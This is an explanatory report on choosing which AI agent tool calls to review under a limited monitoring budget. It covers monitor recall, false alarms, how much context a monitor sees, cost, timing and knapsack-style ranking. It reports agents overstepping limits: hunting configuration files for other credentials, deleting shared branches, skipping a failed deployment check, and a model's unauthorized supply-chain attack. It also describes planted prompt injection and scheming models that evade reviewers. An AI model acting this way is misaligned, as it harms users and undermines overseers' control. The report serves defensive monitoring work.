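# Deciding which AI agent actions to review when monitoring capacity is limited

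## Why most agent actions get less than a full review

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, with little or no human approval between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent can go on to write and run code, manage files and complete jobs that span several applications. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives these examples and adds that people oversee agents less closely, which leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wanted.

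Monitoring means judging an agent's actions, before or after they take effect, so that someone can stop the harmful ones or repair the damage. Agents act too often for anyone to review every action fully, so whoever runs them has to decide which actions get a full review, which get a quick check and which get no review.

### A session and its tool calls

A tool call, or action, is one request by the agent to do something outside itself, such as read a file, run a command or send a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled roughly one million calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, so a coding job is a fair example.

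Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test and then clean up the old branches, which are parallel copies of the code used to try out changes. The agent searches the project for the test, reads the test file, reads the login code, and fetches a web page that documents a library the code uses. It changes two lines and runs the tests, which pass. It lists the branches on the team's shared server and then, with a single command, deletes every branch whose name matches a pattern. These eight tool calls, their results, and the developer's messages form a session.

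Seven of the eight calls did no damage. The last may have destroyed colleagues' work, if the developer meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering report on its coding agent, describes a very similar case from the company's internal incident log.

A monitor is anything that judges an agent's actions, whether a fixed rule, a small classifier, another language model or a person. In the login session, a rule might allow every file read, while a strong model reads the whole session before it allows the deletion. In a full review, the most expensive monitor in use examines the action, either before or after it runs. A review beforehand could have blocked the command that deleted the branches, but a review the next morning could only help the team work out what to restore, if they had kept a backup.

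### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. Examples include deleting the shared branches and a case in the incident log where an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared branch is its own.

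The third cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. In the login session, the library's web page might include an instruction for agents to post the project's passwords to an outside address. The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Such a model might deliberately leave a weakness in the login code while repairing it.

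In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment of this kind in practice. That statement now needs a qualification, because in October the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). AISI treats the case as an alignment failure, but that does not settle whether the model had a goal of its own or pursued its assigned goal without restraint.

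For someone allocating reviews, the four causes fall into two groups. Overeagerness and honest mistakes occur at a fairly steady rate within each kind of action, such as deletions or file edits, regardless of what the monitor reviews. A defender can estimate that rate from past sessions. Prompt injection and misalignment involve an opponent, either the outsider who wrote the planted text or the model itself. An opponent that knows or guesses that nobody reviews file edits can choose a file edit. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, and the defender has to consider the worst damage an opponent could do through each kind of action.

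The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, separates accidental damage from prompt injection in the same way, and worries more about injection. The distinction also affects what protection a given monitor can offer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the reviewing model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They warn against treating it as protection from scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could submit a request that looks harmless, or take only actions that the reviewer never sees.

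The distinction between an accident and an opponent is sometimes unclear. Someone who plants an instruction on a public web page may know nothing about the defender's monitors, in which case the attack is little better aimed at their weaknesses than an accident would be. An overeager agent can also briefly look as if it were evading review. In one case Anthropic logged, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A plausible reason, given by Trębacz and colleagues, is that an agent optimised to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

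### Rare harm and false alarms

Recall and the false positive rate describe a monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful actions the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, counting only the actions it reviews. The base rate is the share of all actions, reviewed or not, that are harmful. When the base rate is low, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

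Take 100,000 calls, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Of the 100 harmful calls it flags 80. Of the 99,900 harmless calls it flags 999. Whoever works through the flags meets about 12 false alarms for each true one, and only 7% of the flags point to real harm. In general, with base rate *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

false alarms per true alarm = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*r* *p*).

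When the base rate *p* is small, halving it roughly doubles the ratio of false alarms to harmful calls caught. Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful calls would raise ten false alarms for each. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

Some monitors in use have a false-alarm rate below the 1% in this illustration. The classifier that replaces the human approver in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, those rates give about five false alarms for each harmful call caught. The miss rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

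Nobody knows how often deployed agents cause serious harm, but the published figures suggest that it is rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest level. The moderate alerts came from at most one session in 10,000, and a session usually contains many calls. The monitor may have missed some harmful sessions, so the real number could be higher, and smaller acts of overeagerness are presumably more common.

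False alarms can also lead people to stop using a monitor. When OpenAI trained an automatic code reviewer that its own engineers use, it accepted modestly lower recall so that a larger share of the reviewer's flags would be correct. It reasoned that people bypass slow or noisy checks, and that a check catches nothing when it is bypassed.

### Compute, delay and attention

Reviews use three scarce resources, the most obvious of which is model compute. According to *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, each check sends part of the session and the pending action to a second model, and on some plans the customer pays for the tokens sent (the word fragments providers use to measure usage).

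A check before the action also makes the agent wait for an answer. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a coding tool with built-in agents, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they wanted a small reviewing model because the agent can't proceed until it answers. They ran the model inside the agent's existing connection to save a network round trip. They were surprised to find that models doing less reasoning were not always faster, because a model that struggled with the policy could spend more time and tokens and still give a worse answer. A two-second check on each of 300 calls adds ten minutes to a session. Reviewing actions afterwards avoids the wait, but by then it is too late to block them.

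Human attention is the hardest of the three to expand. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call it the bottleneck for agent output in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Judging that output takes longer than reading it. At half a minute per call, 100,000 calls would occupy 104 people for an eight-hour day.

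People already supervise fewer individual steps as the work gets longer. Anthropic estimates that a human had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and it regards such estimates as upper bounds. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to the March 2026 report, and 97% according to Anthropic's August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier instead of the user judges the actions that fixed rules have not already allowed.

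A high approval rate alone proves little, because if one call in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer still approves 99.9% of calls. OpenAI's automatic reviewer is more permissive than Claude Code's users. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 ran without review in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a command can touch), and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

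The better evidence is an experiment in the August post. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

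Some of this gap may come from the set-up. The testers weren't risking their own codebases, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The post also doesn't say how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the comparison covers recall but not false positives. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point difference. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

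Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users pick their own mode, and may well keep manual approval for their riskier work. The result also depends on which sessions the safety systems flag in each mode.

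Many users turn off the prompts and so review almost nothing the agent does. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system). At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users whose settings allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a programmer could write.

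Experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. Anthropic found that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the user noticing the problem in time, which may not be possible when an action is irreversible.

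Expertise doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. Participants chose the favoured option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Choosing between two sound methods is very different from spotting a destructive command, so the figure doesn't carry over to reviewing agent actions. The result is still a reason to be cautious about any review in which the reviewer mostly hears the agent's own case.

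In the tester experiment, a person's recall depended on how many prompts came before. Each trivial prompt takes a few seconds and makes the reviewer a little less likely to catch a dangerous one later. This is a reason to send people few actions and choose them well. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure by hand.

### A running example

This report uses a hypothetical fleet of agents to compare, in numbers, different ways of choosing which actions to review. The fleet makes 100,000 calls a day, of four kinds. Loss is measured in arbitrary units, where one unit is the harm done by one bad read or search.

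| Kind of action | Calls per day | Harmful calls per day | Loss per harmful call | Total loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 70,000 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Edits inside the project | 20,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Shell commands and web requests | 9,000 | 27 | 10 | 270 |
| Irreversible or external actions | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 54 | | 797 |

The monitoring budget, the fixed amount of reviewing available in a period, is 10,000 full reviews a day. Each review has 80% recall and finishes in time to block the action, so a flagged harmful call causes no loss. The harmful calls are accidents, so their number doesn't depend on how the defender allocates the reviews. The defender also knows everything in the table, which no real defender does.

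The figures are made up, but the proportions are plausible. Irreversible or external actions make up 1% of the fleet's calls, and Anthropic classed 0.8% of the calls in its sample as irreversible. Shell commands, web requests and irreversible or external actions together make up 10% of the fleet's calls, while 7.2% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot needed to leave the sandbox.

Across the rows, the share of calls that are harmful rises from one in 10,000 for reads to one in 100 for irreversible or external actions. If the full review had the 1% false positive rate from the earlier illustration, it would raise about 125 false alarms for each harmful read it caught, and between one and two for each harmful irreversible or external action.

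Reviewing all 100,000 calls would prevent 80% of the loss, or 638 units a day, but would take ten times the review budget. Reviewing 10,000 calls picked at random would cover a tenth of the harmful ones and prevent about 64 units a day. Reviewing 10,000 reads and searches would prevent less than one unit a day.

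## Deciding what a review consists of and what it costs

The fleet's budget of 10,000 full reviews a day is based on a fixed cost per review. In practice, the defender sets that cost by choosing how much of the session the monitor sees, how strong the monitor is, and whether it judges an action before or after the action runs. With cheaper reviews, the defender can check more actions for the same money, but each review may catch less.

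### How much of the session the monitor sees

A monitor could judge the command that deleted the shared branches by reading only that command. It could also read the developer's request, the earlier tool calls, their results and the agent's explanations, but each addition uses more tokens.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from each addition. The paper studied agents that do penetration testing, or attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. The client decides which systems are in scope, so a scan that is routine on one server can be a crime on another.

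The researchers ran agents built on five different models through 30 tasks in which the most direct solution crossed a boundary set by the request. In an example modelled on one session, the agent had a support analyst's help-desk account and permission only to read the tickets visible to that account. It found an internal address for reassigning tickets and proposed a call that would have made the analyst the owner of a hidden ticket.

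The team took 100 sessions, containing 4,897 tool calls, from these runs. Five of the authors, all professional penetration testers, labelled every call, and the team used their majority vote as the correct label. They marked 7.7% of the calls as violations and were unanimous on 88.1%. Eight models then judged the calls as monitors, each with five different amounts of context, ranging from a fixed policy and the pending call to the whole session up to that point.

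Caldwell and colleagues summarise accuracy with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a monitor's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. The best score, 0.66, came from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), when it read the whole session. It caught about 325 of the roughly 377 violations (86% recall) and raised about 289 false alarms (53% precision).

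The table compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the proprietary models. Costs are in dollars per 1,000 calls judged, at June 2026 prices.

| What the monitor sees | GLM-5.2 recall | GLM-5.2 F1 | GLM-5.2 cost | Opus 4.8 recall | Opus 4.8 F1 | Opus 4.8 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy and pending call | 0% | 0.00 | 0.79 | 2% | 0.03 | 6.79 |
| The same, plus the user's request | 79% | 0.53 | 1.38 | 94% | 0.55 | 4.20 |
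| The same, plus earlier tool calls | 87% | 0.64 | 3.22 | 86% | 0.59 | 9.76 |
| The same, plus summaries of results | 86% | 0.64 | 4.81 | 86% | 0.59 | 16.56 |
| The whole session | 86% | 0.66 | 6.01 | 84% | 0.60 | 17.64 |

For comparison, the researchers scored each human tester against the majority of the other four. The testers averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so the best model agreed with the consensus about as well as the lowest-scoring expert did. The researchers ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

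Including the user's request made by far the largest difference. Recall was close to zero for seven of the eight models without the request and rose to between 60% and 94% with it. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that no fixed policy can enforce a boundary that the user sets anew for each job.

Part of this result follows from the wording of their policy, which permits a call if it stays within what the instruction authorises, so a monitor that never sees the instruction has few grounds to refuse anything. Anthropic got the opposite result when it showed its Claude Code classifier only the tool calls. That variant missed fewer harmful actions than any other, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic's policy has more than twenty block rules and treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When a monitor can't see the request,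 its policy therefore determines whether it errs by allowing too much or by blocking too much.

Adding context beyond the request helped less consistently. Four of the eight models got their best F1 with the request alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 81% to 43% when it was also given the earlier tool calls, although its precision rose from 42% to 58%. Summaries were rarely worth the cost. For Qwen3.6-35B, using summaries cost more than using the whole session, because writing them also takes tokens.

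Anthropic also found that adding the agent's own messages and the tool results to the classifier's input lowered its performance on a test set of overeager actions. The company thinks that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. Framing can hardly explain Sonnet's drop in the penetration tests, since the version with earlier tool calls left out the agent's prose, but length might. Anthropic's classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March, with user messages and tool calls as input. The same model can evidently respond differently to the same kind of context under other instructions and on other tasks, so defenders should test how much context to include on the monitor they use.

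Leaving material out can protect the monitor from manipulation as well as improve its accuracy. Planted instructions enter a session through tool results, and a monitor that reads those results is exposed to the same text as the agent. The agent's prose may contain a persuasive but false reason why the action is safe. Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether an opponent could mislead their monitors, and they regard the scores for the fuller contexts as an upper bound on the performance those contexts can safely provide.

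A monitor that is given less information also loses some legitimate evidence. If a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent names a particular one, Anthropic's classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or invented it. In the login session, only the output of the listing command might show that a branch belonged to a colleague. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for protection against prompt injection.

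Earlier tool calls are harder to leave out of a review. When an agent runs a script it wrote ten minutes ago, the command may contain only the script's name, and the monitor needs the earlier call to predict what the script will do. Without earlier calls, a monitor also can't recognise a slightly altered version of a call it has just refused.

The request can be misleading when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction looks like the user's request to the second agent, so everything in it appears authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user wanted. Another check covers the second agent's full list of actions before the results go back to the first agent.

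For most defenders, reviewing the user's request and the tool calls is a sensible starting point. Anthropic chose this option, and Caldwell and colleagues recommend it, with GLM-5.2, for deployments that need to limit costs. Reviewing the whole session instead nearly doubled the price for both models in the table and improved F1 by less than 0.02.

At the prices in the table, $176 pays for 10,000 reviews by Opus 4.8 given the whole session, or about 55,000 reviews by GLM-5.2 given the request and earlier calls. The GLM-5.2 reviews also had slightly higher recall. The sessions priced here averaged 49 calls, and longer sessions cost more per review.

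### What a flag adds to the price

The model's fee is only part of what a review costs, because someone or something has to deal with each flag. When shown the request and earlier calls, GLM-5.2 flagged 133 of every 1,000 calls. If a person earning $60 an hour spends one minute on each flag, handling the flags costs $133 per 1,000 calls, about forty times the model's fee of $3.22.

For deployments that cannot tolerate a miss, Caldwell and colleagues recommend Opus 4.8 with only the user's request, which costs a dollar more per 1,000 calls and raises recall from 87% to 94%. On their data, it would catch about five more violations and raise about fifty more false alarms per 1,000 calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a violation can do and who has to read the flags.

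Their agents were working on tasks designed to tempt them, and ordinary work produces fewer flags, only about four per 1,000 calls for Anthropic's classifier. Not every flag has to go to a person, either. Anthropic's system tells the agent why it refused an action, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

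F1 is a poor guide to the workload from false alarms, because precision depends on the base rate. When GLM-5.2 read the whole session, it wrongly flagged about 6.4% of harmless calls. If one call in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 74 false alarms for every harmful call caught, and F1 would fall from 0.66 to 0.03. The error rates would probably improve in ordinary work, where harmless calls should be easier to recognise than those made next to a forbidden server. Even so, a defender can predict the workload better by applying a benchmark's recall and false positive rate to the fleet's own base rate than by relying on F1.

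### How strong the monitor is

Larger models usually cost more per token. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists three models at $5, $2.50 and $1 per million input tokens, with output prices in the same proportion, so the largest costs five times as much as the smallest for the same amount of text. The largest is worth using as a monitor only if it catches enough additional harm to justify the difference.

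Training can do a lot to make up for a monitor's small size. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to check tool calls before they run. Real unsafe actions are too rare to provide enough training examples, so they generated sessions in matched groups of four. One session contains an unsafe action at a chosen step. Two others are identical up to that step, but in one the agent declines the action and in the other it finds a safe way to continue. The fourth uses the same tools for ordinary work, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

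On two sets of individual tool calls, the trained model averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5.4 and 79.3% for the small model it was trained from. It scored 95.7% on one set but only 73.8% on the other, below three guard models built to moderate ordinary text. When Zheng and colleagues let the model block actions by working agents, attacks succeeded 77.3% less often than with no guard, and the agents' performance on legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points.

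In the penetration tests, too, price was an unreliable sign of quality. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on F1 at about a third of the price per call. A defender therefore needs to compare candidate models on labelled actions from the fleet. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the tests of the company's internal monitoring, and an organisation with few recorded incidents can use simulated attacks instead. Each candidate should also have its own instructions, since instructions tuned for one model may make the others look weaker than they are.

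### A strong monitor on a few actions or a weak one on all

Suppose a weak monitor has 20% recall, and a strong one has 80% recall but costs five times as much per review. A budget just large enough for the weak monitor to review every action would let the strong monitor review one action in five.

If the defender picks that fifth at random, it contains a fifth of the harm, and the strong monitor catches 0.2 × 80% = 16% of the total. The weak monitor catches 20% by reviewing everything, so it does better. If the defender can instead pick a fifth that contains 60% of the harm, the strong monitor catches 0.6 × 80% = 48%, more than twice as much as the weak one.

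The two approaches break even when the chosen fifth holds a share *h* of the harm such that

*h* × 80% = 20%, which gives *h* = 25%.

A random fifth would hold about 20% of the harm, so the defender's selection only has to be slightly better than chance. The break-even share is the weak monitor's recall divided by the strong monitor's, so it rises quickly as the weak monitor improves. If better instructions raised the weak monitor's recall to 40%, the chosen fifth would have to hold half the harm.

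The strong monitor's recall is four times the weak one's, so if actions were reviewed at random, it would catch more for the same money as long as it cost less than four times as much. At five times the price, it catches more only if the actions it reviews are selected better than at random.

A model of middling size complicates the comparison. Suppose it has 60% recall, and the three monitors have prices in the ratio 1 to 2.5 to 5, as in OpenAI's June price list. The same budget would then give these results for actions picked at random:

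| Monitor | Share of actions reviewed | Recall on reviewed actions | Share of all harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Large | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The middle model does best here, and it can also beat the large one when the defender chooses well which actions to review. If the most dangerous fifth of actions accounts for 60% of the harm and the next fifth for more than 20%, the middle model catches more by reviewing both fifths than the large model does by reviewing only the first. The large model does better when the harm is concentrated in very few actions.

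In the invented fleet, 10,000 strong reviews cost as much as 50,000 weak ones. Spread at random, the weak reviews would prevent about 80 units of loss a day and the strong ones 64. The strong reviews would prevent more than 80 units if the tenth of calls they cover held more than 12.5% of the loss. This is easy to achieve because irreversible or external actions make up 1% of the fleet's calls and 63% of its loss.

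Even with a larger budget, the weak monitor could prevent only about 159 units, by reviewing all 100,000 calls. Running it again on the same calls would add little because it would mostly repeat its mistakes. With enough money, the strong monitor could in principle prevent 638.

These calculations assume that each monitor has the same recall on every kind of action. A weak model may be quite good at spotting a mass deletion but nearly useless at spotting a subtle change to login code. If so, the defender should repeat the calculation for each kind of action, and may choose different monitors for different kinds.

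### Before or after the action runs

The value of a late review depends on how much of the damage someone can still undo. If a harmful action would cause loss *L*, a monitor with recall *r* saves *rL* on average by reviewing it in advance. A late review saves *rsL* on average, where *s* is the share of the loss that is still recoverable when the flag arrives.

The value of *s* is close to zero for an email to a customer or a password sent to a stranger, but it may be close to one for an edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project without calling the classifier because people can review the changes through version control.

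If each review in advance makes the agent wait two seconds, reviewing 1,000 of the fleet's irreversible or external actions adds 33 minutes of waiting, and so does reviewing 1,000 edits. Reviewing the irreversible or external actions in advance saves 400 units of loss, none of which a late review could recover. Reviewing the edits in advance saves 0.8 units. If nine tenths of the damage from a bad edit is recoverable, a late review of the edits saves 0.72 units, so the 33 minutes of waiting save only 0.08 units more.

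Waiting for approval quickly becomes impractical as reviewers get slower. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents assigned each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion, and that OpenAI's long-term aim was to block actions in real time. Thirty minutes is quick for an investigation but too slow for approvals, because an agent that waited that long for each of ten approvals would be idle for five hours. If the agent doesn't wait and makes two calls a minute, it will have made another 60 by the time a harmful call is flagged 30 minutes later, and some of those may build on the harmful call.

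OpenAI accepts the delay when it considers the risk high enough. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may pause an answer on a dangerous cybersecurity or biology topic while a larger model reads the conversation, and it warned users that this would slow some requests. Those checks apply to a model's answers, but the same arrangement works for tool calls if the agent waits only when an action is both suspicious and hard to undo.

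Late reviews are also cheaper because the monitor reads less text. A monitor that checks every call in advance with the whole session as context has to reread the earlier calls and results each time. If each call and its result add one block of text, checking a session of *n* calls this way requires reading 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 blocks, while a single review at the end requires only *n*. At 49 calls, the average in the penetration tests, the monitor would read 1,225 blocks instead of 49, or 25 times as much text.

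Providers reduce this cost by storing text that a model has already processed. At OpenAI's June prices, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, and rereading it costs a tenth of the normal rate. The 49 checks in advance would then cost as much as about 179 blocks at the normal rate, so the ratio falls from 25 to a little under 4. Unlike a check that holds up an agent, a late review can also be postponed until computers are less busy.

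A monitor that reads the whole session once may miss more bad calls than one that reviews each call separately, because it has to find one bad call among 49. But it can also see what happened after each call. It may find that an alarming command touched only temporary files, or that a series of harmless-looking steps copied a customer database.

Some actions are easy to undo only for a limited time, so a review that happens after the action needs a deadline. An edit to the login code is easy to undo until someone releases the new version. After that, users may have lost data by the time anyone undoes the edit. A nightly review is soon enough for code that the team releases weekly, but not for code that goes live within minutes. For code that goes live that quickly, the defender can leave the edits for later and review the release itself before it runs, since the release makes the edits hard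 to undo.

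## Ranking actions by the harm a review prevents

A defender who has chosen a kind of review and knows its price can work out what each review buys. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being harmful and would cause a loss *L* if it were. Reviewing it in advance, with a monitor of recall *r*, prevents a loss of *p* × *L* × *r* on average. Dividing by the cost of the review, *c*, gives its value per unit of budget:

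value of a review = *p* × *L* × *r* / *c*.

The defender reviews actions from highest value to lowest until the budget runs out. For a late review, the defender also multiplies the value by *s*, the share of the loss still recoverable.

All reviews in the invented fleet cost the same and have 80% recall, so the ranking depends only on *p* and *L*.

| Kind of action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Loss prevented per review |
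|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or external actions | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Shell commands and web requests | 3 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.024 |
| Edits inside the project | 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 0.0008 |
| Reads and searches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.00008 |

One review of an irreversible or external action prevents as much loss as 5,000 reviews of reads. Ranking by the chance of harm alone would give the same order here only because the more likely harms in this fleet are also the larger ones. Reviewing a database change with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 500 units of value would prevent far more loss than reviewing a shell command, even though the shell command is three times as likely to be harmful.

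Recall is the hardest factor to estimate for each kind of action, and whether a defender can ignore it depends on how much it varies. Workplace safety agencies have a similar problem because they can inspect only a tiny proportion of workplaces (The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, 2024). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a US programme that chose some of its inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries, which amounts to ranking by *p* × *L*.

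In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a case where ranking by the estimated chance of error alone works poorly. They took 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by chance of error sent about 142 wrong answers to the reviewer, who had enough evidence to correct only about 43. A ranking that also weighed severity and ease of correction sent 144 wrong answers, of which about 102 were correctable. The design guaranteed part of this gain, because the researchers set the ease of correction by hand for each type of error, and the type also largely decided which errors counted as correctable. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed.

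Ease of correction matters more for late reviews, where it corresponds to *s*, than when a monitor blocks an action in advance, because blocking doesn't require knowing what the agent should have done instead.

A review also adds value only by preventing harm that the other safeguards would miss. If a sandbox already stops half the harm from shell commands, reviewing one prevents 0.012 units of harm instead of 0.024. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2026) applies this idea to getting a second opinion from a stronger model. It measures the value of each call by how far the call moves the verdict towards the correct answer. The value is negative when the stronger model overturns a correct verdict.

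### Spending the budget from the top down

Let *x*ᵢ be the number of reviews the defender gives to actions of kind *i*, *n*ᵢ the number of such actions, *v*ᵢ the loss one review prevents and *c*ᵢ its cost. With a budget *B*, the task is to

maximise *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … subject to *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … ≤ *B* and 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *n*ᵢ.

This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag that holds a limited weight with divisible materials, such as gold dust and flour, to get the greatest total value. The solution, which George Dantzig published in 1957, is to take as much as possible of the material with the most value per unit of weight, then move on to the next best.

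A swap argument shows that the best plan must work down the ranking. Suppose a plan leaves some actions of kind *i* unreviewed and spends money on kind *j*, although *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is higher than *v*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ. Moving one unit of budget from *j* to *i* keeps total spending the same and prevents an extra *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ/*c*ⱼ of loss, so the original plan was not the best one.

The table compares this rule with picking actions at random, for budgets above and below the fleet's 10,000 reviews. Without monitoring, the fleet loses 797 units a day.

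| Reviews a day | Loss prevented, picked at random | Loss prevented, highest value first | Loss prevented by one more ranked review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 400 | 0.024 |
| 5,000 | 32 | 496 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 616 | 0.0008 |
| 20,000 | 128 | 624 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000 | 638 | 638 | – |

With 10,000 reviews, random sampling prevents 8% of the loss, while ranking prevents 77% by covering every shell command, web request, and irreversible or external action. Halving the budget to 5,000 reviews prevents 120 fewer units of loss. Doubling it to 20,000 prevents only 8 more, because the extra reviews all go to project edits.

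The last column is effectively the most the defender should be willing to pay for another review. It falls 30-fold once reviews cover the two risky kinds of action, and at that point the money may be better spent on improving the monitor. Raising recall from 80% to 90% on the same 10,000 actions would prevent another 77 units of harm.

Leaving some review capacity unused may even be best. At a 1% false positive rate, reviewing 10,000 edits would raise about 100 false alarms and prevent 8 units of loss. If the wasted time and interrupted work from each false alarm cause more than 0.08 units of loss, those reviews cause more loss than they prevent.

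Reviewer fatigue is another reason to stop early. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person who reviews the first 25 actions perfectly and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer received the riskiest-looking 64% of 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer received all 125. The result follows from the assumed decline, and the size of the effect is a guess, but Anthropic's paid testers also approved dangerous commands more often as they saw more prompts.

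The knapsack solution is exact only if the last item is divisible. Suppose a human investigator has ten hours and three possible cases. One takes six hours and would prevent 7 units of loss, and the other two take five hours each and would prevent 5 units each. The six-hour case has the best value per hour, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, so the investigator prevents 7 units of loss instead of 10. Finding the best combination of indivisible items is a much harder problem. This matters little for the fleet, because the shortfall is never more than the value of the first review that doesn't fit, and each review takes a tiny part of the budget.

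### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

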